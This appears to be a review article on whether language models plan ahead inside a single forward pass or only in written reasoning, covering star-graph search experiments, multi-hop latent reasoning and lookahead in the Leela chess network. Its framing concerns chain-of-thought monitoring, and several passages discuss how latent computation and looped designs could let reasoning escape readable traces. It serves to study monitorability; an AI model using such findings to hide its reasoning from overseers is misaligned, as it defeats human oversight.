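# Do language models look ahead? Causal tests of forward passes and written reasoning

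## What a forward pass is and what counts as looking ahead

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Lookahead means working out the consequences of an action, one or more steps ahead, and taking them into account when choosing that action. A chess program looks ahead when it rejects a capture because of the reply the capture would allow. A language model could look ahead within a forward pass, which is a single run of the input through all the model's layers that yields a probability for each possible next piece of text. It could also look ahead in its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that many recent models write before they answer.

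The difference matters in practice because people can read a trace but not a forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, recommends that developers monitor traces for signs of intended misbehaviour. Part of the argument is that sufficiently hard tasks force a model to reason in writing. That argument would be weaker if models could plan well within a forward pass, or if their written plans did not affect what they then did.

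### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, from a couple of dozen to more than a hundred. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to those numbers, so each position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream, to which every layer contributes. The numbers inside the network, at any stage, are called activations.

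Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A component called an attention head reads the residual stream at earlier tokens and writes to the stream at the current one. Researchers can therefore trace an answer backwards. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) starts from the heads that write the answer, finds the stream each head read from, looks for the heads in lower layers that put the information there, and repeats this down to the first layer. The second part is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

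During a forward pass, information can move only up to higher layers or along to later positions. Suppose the twentieth layer, at some position, computes that a certain move loses a piece. Higher layers can use that result at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The third layer cannot use it at any position, because it receives only the output of the layers below it. A standard transformer cannot rerun a layer when a problem is hard, so the number of steps it can perform in sequence during a pass depends on its architecture and not on the difficulty of the question.

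*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures serial computation by the longest chain of simple operations that have to run in sequence. The measure ignores how much work is done in parallel, and a transformer does a great deal in parallel. In a single pass, a model could therefore in principle evaluate many candidate moves at once, but following one line of play a long way would be much harder.

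Some newer designs loosen the restriction. In a looped transformer, the activations go through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reported that OpenAI had used this method for part of its Astra model. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, multiply the depth of a loop by the number of times it runs, so sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. A looped pass still ends after a finite number of steps, but designers can increase that number without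 adding layers.

A language model that writes out enough text can follow a far longer chain of reasoning than a single forward pass allows. Each token it produces becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so the model can build on conclusions it reached in the last layer. Korbak and colleagues describe the written trace as working memory, and as the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

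Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that when a model writes "aha", the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that token. The new pass can also attend to the activations at all earlier positions, but those have not changed.

Text also allows explicit backtracking, which means abandoning a line of thought and returning to an earlier choice. A model can write that a move fails and then try another candidate, and the record of the failure stays available to every later pass. A single pass has no equivalent, although higher layers can add something that cancels what lower layers wrote. Experiments must determine whether they do so in practice.

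### Search trees and minimax

Researchers who study games describe lookahead as a search tree. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) study language models using four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a small board and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose this game partly because chess and Go are so common in training data that a model might play them from memory.

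Suppose Black has three pieces in a line with an empty cell at the end. White has two in a line elsewhere and is to move, and is considering whether to extend that line to three or block Black's. The current position is the root of the tree. Each of White's two moves is a branch, which leads to Black's possible replies. A single move by one player is a ply. Depth is the number of plies ahead that the tree extends, and breadth is the number of first moves considered, so this tree has a depth of two and a breadth of two.

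Minimax is the standard rule for choosing a move from such a tree. It assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so White should pick the move whose worst outcome is best. If White extends the line, most of Black's replies do no harm, but one completes four and wins, so the move counts as a loss. If White blocks, no reply wins at once, so White should block. In a deeper tree, the rule is applied from the furthest positions back to the root, taking the best option for White wherever White is to move and the worst for White wherever Black is.

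White could also have found the block without considering any replies. A player who has learned that an open line of three is dangerous can picture the board after each candidate move and choose one that removes the danger. Chen and colleagues call this kind of decision rule myopic. Both methods lead to the same move, so an observer who sees only the move cannot tell which method White used.

A reasoning trace describes the tree of possible moves in sentences. Shallow text discusses only the model's own candidate move, at depth one, while deep text also covers replies and later moves. A forward pass contains no sentences, so lookahead there would have to consist of activations that represent later events and influence the present choice. This unwritten lookahead is called latent planning.

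*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines looking ahead strictly for ordinary text. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that both causes that word or concept to appear later and shapes the words in between to fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because "accountant" follows.

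### Present, used and decisive

Reports that a model "plans" often fail to distinguish three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that information about the future is present in the activations or the text. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, meaning that some later part of the computation depends on it. The strongest is that the information determines the outcome, meaning that the model would have chosen differently without it. For example, a game-playing model could represent an opponent's strong reply to the move it ranks highest, become somewhat less likely to play that move, and still play it. In that case, the information is present and used but does not change the model's choice.

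Researchers usually test whether information is present in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read that information from them. If a probe can recover the opponent's next move, the activations contain information about that move, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning.

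It is easy to misjudge even whether a plan is present. In *Can Transformers Plan in a Single Forward Pass?*, Shirsath (2025) asked a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, for a three-point argument in favour of teaching logic in kindergarten. Shirsath then looked for features (interpretable components of the activations) that were active before the first point and again in the third, but not in the first two. About thirty of some 16,000 features met this criterion. Most turned out to respond to synonyms that occurred in both places. One looked like a plan to end on the love of learning, but further tests showed that it also fired on unrelated topics. This was a small exploratory project, and Shirsath says it does not rule out planning in larger models, but it shows how easily a search for plans can find features that only resemble them.

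To show that a model uses information, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on two different inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, later computation depends on what that activation carries, and if the model's choice flips, the activation was decisive in that case. To identify what the activation carries, researchers also need a probe or a pair of inputs that differ only in the future event of interest.

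Feature steering raises or lowers a feature to see what it causes. It can support the claim that the model uses the feature and, where the choice follows the feature, that the feature is decisive. Setting a feature to zero tests whether the model was relying on it. Boosting it to several times its normal strength shows what it can cause, which may be more than it usually causes. Even a clear effect does not necessarily show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". Removing an early representation of "Austin" might well stop the model from writing "Austin" later, but that would not show that the representation helped produce "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital.

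The corresponding intervention for written reasoning is to delete part of a trace and have the model answer from what remains. If the answer changes, the deleted part mattered to it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that part, or the rest of the trace may have contained the same information. The result can also depend on whether the model is allowed to rewrite the text that followed the deleted part.

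### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Most of the debate about planning has not used such tests. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known sceptical case in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but can help by proposing candidate plans for other software to verify. Chen and colleagues take the underlying claim to be that generating tokens this way cannot support systematic search and backtracking.

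Part of the case is theoretical. A model spends the same amount of time on every token, whatever the question. Some questions in logic have no upper limit on the time needed to answer them, so a system that answers in constant time cannot be reasoning through them.

In the group's original studies, GPT-4 did best, but only about 12% of its plans worked. Renaming actions and objects, which does not affect a conventional planning program, greatly changed how well language models did. Given no worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, but none in a version with misleading names. The group concluded that the models were more likely retrieving approximate plans than making them.

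The argument from constant time is good against a single forward pass but much weaker against a model that writes a trace, because such a model can spend more passes on a harder problem. The 2024 paper already rejects this reply, arguing that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original task. That position was easier to defend when step-by-step prompting did little to improve planning scores. Later that year, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length. They called its result on their own benchmark "a quantum improvement", though it was still far from a perfect score.

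Scores have since risen much further. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, some needing plans of more than a thousand steps, and checked every answer with validation software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, the strongest conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When every name was replaced by a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

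The model's traces show that it recognised familiar puzzles despite the disguise in four of the eight domains. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised. Simple recall of familiar puzzles cannot explain this result, and the claim that language models cannot produce working plans no longer holds.

A model can solve a planning problem without searching. In Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often follow a well-known recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from scratch. This can produce a valid plan hundreds of steps long without comparing any two alternatives. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a model might search properly and still fail if it misjudges the positions it reaches or runs out of tokens, as Gemini sometimes did when it hit the limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. We also can't tell from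 a success rate whether the model did the work in the trace or inside the forward passes that produced it.

The sceptics now focus on models' reasoning traces rather than their plans. In their 2025 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing intermediate text improves accuracy but deny that the text need be meaningful reasoning. Their evidence includes small transformers that they trained to solve mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps that a standard path-finding algorithm had taken. Models trained with each maze paired with the steps for a different maze did as well as those trained on the correct records, or better. This shows that irrelevant text can help, but because these models were built for one narrow task, it leaves open how much of a commercial model's trace is irrelevant in this way.

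Chen and colleagues object that both sides have relied mainly on outcomes. They propose instead to check whether a trace has the structure of a search, and then whether that search determines the move.

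## How many steps ahead one forward pass can compute

A forward pass has to fit any search into its layers, but the search isn't limited to one step per layer, because some methods cover several steps at once.

### What theory allows

In a chain of nine points where 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and so on, a model that followed one link per layer would need eight layers to work out whether 1 leads to 9. A faster method works on all the points at once. The first layer stores, at each point, the point it leads to. The second layer copies what is stored at point 2 to point 1, which gives point 1 a route to 3. Point 3 gains a route to 5 in the same way. The third layer copies the route stored at point 3 to point 1, so point 1 has a route to 5, and point 5 now has a route to 9. The fourth layer joins these two routes. Each further layer doubles the distance, so ten layers could in theory cover 512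 steps.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found this method, which they call path-merging, in small transformers they trained. The method is consistent with earlier proofs, which they cite, that the number of layers a transformer needs to decide whether two points in a graph are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

The doubling method takes up room in the activations because each point has to carry a record of every point it can reach. The method also needs all the links in advance, so that it can join the far end of a route before working out the near end. A prompt can list all the links, but a board game doesn't provide them, at least not directly, because a player has to work out the position after the first move before considering the replies to it.

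Writing tokens removes the limit on the number of steps a model can compute. Saparov and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But they point out that such proofs concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. The proofs don't establish whether training will ever find that setting, which is the question behind most of the experiments below.

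### A puzzle with no local clue

The usual test uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length spread out from a central point, and the model has to identify the branch that leads to a given target. Suppose the central point is 0 and the branches are 0-4-7-2 and 0-5-1-9. The prompt lists the links in random order, such as 7-2, 0-5, 4-7, 1-9, 0-4, 5-1, and gives 9 as the target. The correct first step from 0 is 5.

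The model cannot find the answer from the links near the source alone. Both 4 and 5 are neighbours of 0, each has one further link, and both branches are three links long. If the target were 2 instead, the answer would be 4, even though the list of links would be the same. The link that contains the target is not enough either, because it connects 9 only to 1, which is not a neighbour of 0. The model has to combine links. It can follow both branches outwards until one reaches 9, or it can start at the target and go from 9 to 1 and from 1 to 5. Tracing backwards is easier because only one path leads back from the target.

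If branches have two links, a model could answer with a single lookup by naming the point next to the target, so tests of lookahead need branches of at least three links. Researchers count the three links between 0 and 9 as three steps, although two lookups are enough to name 5.

### The failure that started the debate

In 2024, star graphs looked like strong evidence that language models could not learn to plan. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) worried that training might never teach a model to predict good next steps. They thought this was a deeper problem than the familiar objection that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has a chance of more than 86% of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it has still learned to predict good next steps, and other software could catch its mistakes and make it backtrack.

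The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the standard way of training a language model. The model learns to predict each token of a training answer from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the answer is the whole path, 0-5-1-9. When the model learns to predict 1, it already has the 5, so it only has to find the link that starts with 5. It can find the 9 the same way, from the 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

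Only the first step, 5, requires lookahead, so once the shortcut handles the other tokens, the model can learn lookahead only from that one. This is difficult because a method that gets most of the steps right usually gives a wrong answer, just as a hopeless method does. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work, and training would give little indication that the model was getting closer to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions, with a search time that grows exponentially in the number of steps.

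The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger one that had already learned from ordinary text (GPT-2 Large), and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. With up to 200,000 training graphs, the models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a branch at random. When given a wrong first step, the models followed that branch to its end in nearly every setting, as the shortcut predicts.

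Two changes to the training helped. When the answer was written backwards from the target, even models trained from scratch could solve the task. This shows that a model can trace a path backwards in writing, with one lookup per token, but not that it can do so within a pass. In the second change, which is more relevant here, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier answer tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most settings it could not fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs it succeeded and got the first step right on new examples. The network was therefore capable of at least some lookahead that ordinary training had failed to produce.

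*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that the result was a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task, and that it led to the conjecture that models would fail in the same way on harder planning tasks. That conjecture now looks too pessimistic.

### Training on easy and hard graphs together

Saparov and colleagues trained models on graphs of many depths and asked for only the next point on the route, which removes the shortcut. They measured a graph's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far a model must search from the start before it can tell the right route from the wrong ones. In randomly generated graphs this is usually only one or two steps, so they built a "balanced" training set in which every depth was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help.

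The main model had only six layers but trained on 883 million examples. When trained on the balanced set, it scored at least 96% at every depth from one to twenty. When trained on random graphs, it scored 93% at depth four but 26% at depth five, even though its training data included some graphs that deep. A model trained on star graphs of mixed sizes scored at least 92% on the balanced test at every depth. So a forward pass can search twenty steps ahead, even in a network far smaller than any commercial language model.

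The researchers also altered individual attention weights and parts of the input to see which changes affected the prediction, then used the results to reconstruct the operations that led to the answer. Path-merging explained more than 90% of the examples they examined in the balanced model at each depth, compared with 5% or fewer in an untrained network. This is better evidence than a probe could provide because it rests on interventions.

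Many of the model's path merges joined smaller sets of points than they could have, presumably because the model had more layers than it needed. This may be why a second model, trained on depths up to twelve, scored 96% at depth fourteen but only 67% at depth sixteen.

These successes came on small graphs of up to 41 points. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs learned the task. On graphs of up to 31 points, a network with 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) learned no more reliably than one with about a million. When the model could write out its search, it needed only three or four layers, but it still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not give transformers a robust ability to search.

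### The depth ceiling

Two groups had used much the same puzzle and reached nearly opposite results. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) argue that the mix of training depths explains the difference. A model that has learned to solve three-step graphs needs only one more round of the same computation to solve four-step ones, so a mixture of depths lets it build up gradually. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could find the method without such a mixture.

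In their version, the model outputs only the first step, which leaves no later tokens to copy from. Each training run uses graphs of a single depth, so the model cannot train on easier ones. The labels are random, the links are shuffled, and the graphs have two, three, four, five or ten branches.

Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a guess is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore use a skill score. With *k* branches,

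skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Skill is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

A model counts as reaching a given depth if it beats guessing on at least one of the five branch counts, by a margin that chance would produce no more than once in 100,000 tests. Passing is therefore strong evidence of some ability, but a model can pass while getting most answers wrong. For the OpenAI models, which were tested on 100 graphs per setting, 26 correct answers on ten-branch graphs would be enough. The table shows the greatest depth each model reached.

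| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
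| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4 (train it further), so they tested it as it was, with its written reasoning switched off. With examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. At depth eight, it did no better than guessing.

Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with the number of steps. The small transformer failed on three-step graphs with ten branches, which the smallest Qwen model solved perfectly, but neither could solve four-step graphs. Increasing the small transformer from eight layers to 16 or 32 did not help either, which is evidence against the simplest explanation of the limit, that the network has too few layers.

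The way the models learned points to a different explanation. They first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which brought them to chance accuracy. Their accuracy then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect or stayed at chance, with little in between. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it memorised the training graphs. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed with four branches and succeeded with the other numbers. A model that could not compute five steps would not show this pattern. The models seem to have learned the method in some training runs but not in others. If so, more runs or more data might raise the ceiling somewhat.

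### Discovering a method and executing it

Xu and colleagues tested this by giving models graphs deeper than any they had trained on. Models fine-tuned on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never beat chance at those depths, but models fine-tuned only on five-step graphs beat chance at up to eight steps. Models could therefore execute a method at depths where they could not discover it, because training at depth six offers almost no reward for a partly correct method, while a method learned at depth five needs only one more repetition to work at depth six.

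Execution has limits too. As the graphs got deeper, models often named a point on the correct branch that was not its first point, such as 1 instead of 5 in the puzzle above. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model starting to trace back from the target and stopping too soon. These mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, but in its case they may have a simpler explanation. The model had trained only on three-step graphs, where the answer is always two points back from the target, and a fixed rule of going back two points would produce the same errors on deeper graphs. A fixed rule cannot explain the results of the larger models, which also solved graphs shallower than the ones they had trained on.

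Attention patterns in the small transformer also suggest backward tracing. Where it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the links between target and source, and with four or five branches, lower layers attended to the target and higher layers to links nearer the source. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on these patterns, so the evidence that this network traces backwards is weaker than the evidence that Saparov's network merges paths.

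The researchers also trained models to write down each point on the way back from the target before naming the first step. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect on graphs twenty steps deep. The puzzle is thus easy for a model that can write out the steps, but writing alone may not explain the improvement, because the training answers also spelled out the method one step at a time.

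In a follow-up, Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write the full backward path, then removed the written steps one by one, so that the network had to compute more of the path internally. On graphs with two branches, it learned to solve six steps perfectly without writing anything. The same network had stalled at three steps when it had to find a method for itself. With three or more branches, the benefit disappeared beyond depth three. The original ceiling was therefore not the most this network could compute, at least on graphs with two branches.

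Whether this reassures people who monitor written reasoning depends on how models are trained. Ordinary text and code contain easy and hard versions of many problems, which is closer to Saparov's mixture than to training at a single depth. Xu and colleagues chose the harder condition to test what a model can discover without a graded set of examples. GPT-5.4's ceiling of seven, by contrast, measures what the model could do after whatever training OpenAI had given it.

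### Information about later steps and other routes

A correct first step does not reveal whether the model had worked out the rest of the route, or considered any other. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of both in activations. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

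I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that A and B can take. If A and B are unrelated, the result is zero. Activations are too large and detailed for this calculation, so the researchers trained a second network to compress them into a small set of codes and compared the codes.

The first comparison measured how much information the activations from the prompt shared with the model's state at each later token. In an artificial language with mostly local grammar rules, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens, but in a path-finding task it stayed high. On short paths, the activations from the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, which would make sense if the model was working backwards from the goal. How far ahead the information extends therefore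 seems to depend on what the task demands.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether a model represents alternatives to the path it chooses, using graphs with two correct paths and one decoy that did not lead to the goal. When the model answered correctly, they compared how much the prompt's activations revealed about the other correct path with how much they revealed about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on longer ones, where the model was right only 60% of the time. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once raised the ratio to 1.82 and accuracy to 85% on the longer paths, but slightly lowered both on the short ones.

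The decoy is a useful control because all three paths appear in the prompt, so a model that merely stored the prompt would not be expected to favour one. But the study is observational, as the researchers did not change the information about the alternative path to see whether the choice changed. A high ratio also does not show that the model compared the two correct paths, because it could find both by tracing backwards from the goal.

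### Training a model to look ahead

If ordinary training rarely produces deep lookahead, developers could train models for it directly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a small Sudoku as an example. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A standard model must fill in the first cell before the later one.

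Latent lookahead lets the model work on later cells before writing anything in them. At chosen places, the model takes the activations from the top of the network, feeds them back in as if they were the next token, and repeats this for a set number of steps before producing a visible token. It is trained to predict the corresponding future token of the correct answer at each hidden step. The hidden steps can also attend to one another in both directions, so a conclusion about the third cell can change the prediction for the first.

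On full-sized Sudoku, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. A model given the same number of extra tokens with no content stayed at 12.5%, so the extra computation alone did not produce the gain. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.8% on the ProsQA logic problems, but only from 18.5% to 21.5% on mazes.

Latent lookahead runs several forward passes in a row without making any single pass deeper. It provides much of the serial computation of a written trace, but produces no readable text between passes.

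### What newer models can do without writing

Outside graph puzzles, researchers often use questions that chain facts. "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" takes two steps, or hops, because Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. A model that must answer immediately has to recall the first fact early enough for later layers to look up the second.

Models used to be poor at combining two facts in one forward pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so that the combined answer could not have appeared in earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Ordinary training develops the skill slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion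 tokens, correctly answered only about half of the two-hop questions about birth years, although they got nearly all the one-hop versions right, and smaller models mostly guessed on the two-hop questions.

Commercial models have gone further. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any reasoning, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures may be inaccurate because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround.

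Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts, not chaining them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

Adding meaningless text (a string of numbers from 1 to 300) after the question also helped. Without it, Gemini scored only 46% and 18%. The prompt fixes these filler tokens in advance, so they cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. But they let the model compute at more positions in parallel, and recent models can apparently use these extra positions.

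The newest results show a much larger jump. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models maths problems to solve without written working and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier models had managed about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

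Forty minutes of a student's time can't be converted into a number of steps, because a maths problem may contain many calculations that a model can do in parallel, and it may resemble problems the model has met before. A star graph rules out both. Still, the result makes it risky to treat GPT-5.4's seven steps as a limit for current models. If Kahn's report about Astra's looped layers is right, that design may account for part of the gain.

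## Future moves inside a chess network

The clearest evidence that a network can look ahead in a single forward pass comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network that its developers had trained to play well, not to demonstrate planning.

### How Leela chooses a move

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with a search program that explores many lines of play. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. A program that played without search on the website Lichess, using only a policy network, reached a rating of over 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

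The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

This design suggested where to look for future moves. If the network stores its next move on the square where the piece will land, it might store later moves the same way. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that in related networks, features for tactics such as forks and pins were most active on the squares involved.

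### Finding positions that call for lookahead

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is two plies after the knight move, and it is the reason to give up the knight. Below, "follow-up" means the player's second move in a line like this one.

Many good chess moves need no such calculation because they follow from a rule of thumb such as "capture the undefended piece". Jenner and colleagues therefore filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three plies. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that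 the line was largely forced. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5% of the original set) remained.

The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves. They don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, or that it used rules of thumb on the discarded puzzles. A large network might calculate a move that a small one finds by rules of thumb.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece that had just moved there. Most of the effects described below were weaker when the two squares differed.

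### Evidence of the follow-up move

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked a change that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the weak network, so the change mattered for reasons that simple rules tended not to capture. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted version.

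They measured the damage in log odds, which for a move with probability *p* are

log odds = ln [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ].

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle, which excluded the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

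The square where patching had the most effect also changed with depth. It was the altered square in early layers, the follow-up's landing square in middle layers, and the first move's landing square in late layers. In the example, information about h4 seems to travel to g6, where the network needs it to score the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues found that attention head L12H12, in layer 12, appears to carry this information. They zeroed the single attention weight that moves information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, yet zeroing this one lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head did much less damage overall. However, those other weights mattered more in puzzles where the first move and the reply land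 on different squares, so this link is probably specific to certain kinds of tactics.

Other heads have attention patterns that match how a particular piece moves. A rook head at h4, for example, could provide information about what a rook there would attack. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up from carrying information from its landing square to other squares. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continued beyond the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. This is the best evidence that Leela uses the consequences of the follow-up as well as its location.

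Finally, the researchers trained a probe to identify the follow-up. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe scores every square *y* as a possible landing square for the follow-up:

score(*y*) = *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(first) + *c*.

Here *h*(*y*) is the list of activations at square *y*, *h*(first) is the list at the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The formula copies the way an attention head computes how much weight one square gives another. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Accuracy this high is possible partly because the filter kept only puzzles with a largely forced line.

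The interventions show that Leela uses this information, but they don't establish whether it works through the moves in order or recognises a familiar combination as a whole. Either way, its choice of the first move depends on a representation of a later one.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and reported lookahead of up to seven moves. This figure counts plies, or moves by either side, starting with the move about to be played, so the seventh is the player's fourth move. A probe for that move's landing square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching the square had a small effect. The evidence for the player's third move, at the fifth ply, is stronger, although that move's importance varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

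Head L12H12 could also carry information directly from the landing square of the player's third move to the landing square of the first. It did so most clearly when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to. The head responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and later in it, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several depths.

The evidence that Leela accounts for the opponent's best reply, as in minimax, is weaker than the evidence that it represents its own later moves. Cruz could read the opponent's replies from the activations with a probe, but patching the activations at the replies' landing squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

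Search also requires considering more than one candidate move. From about four million puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the follow-up's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line, so Leela must represent both lines. But because probabilities must sum to one, lowering one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. The result therefore does not show that Leela compares the lines before the final scoring.

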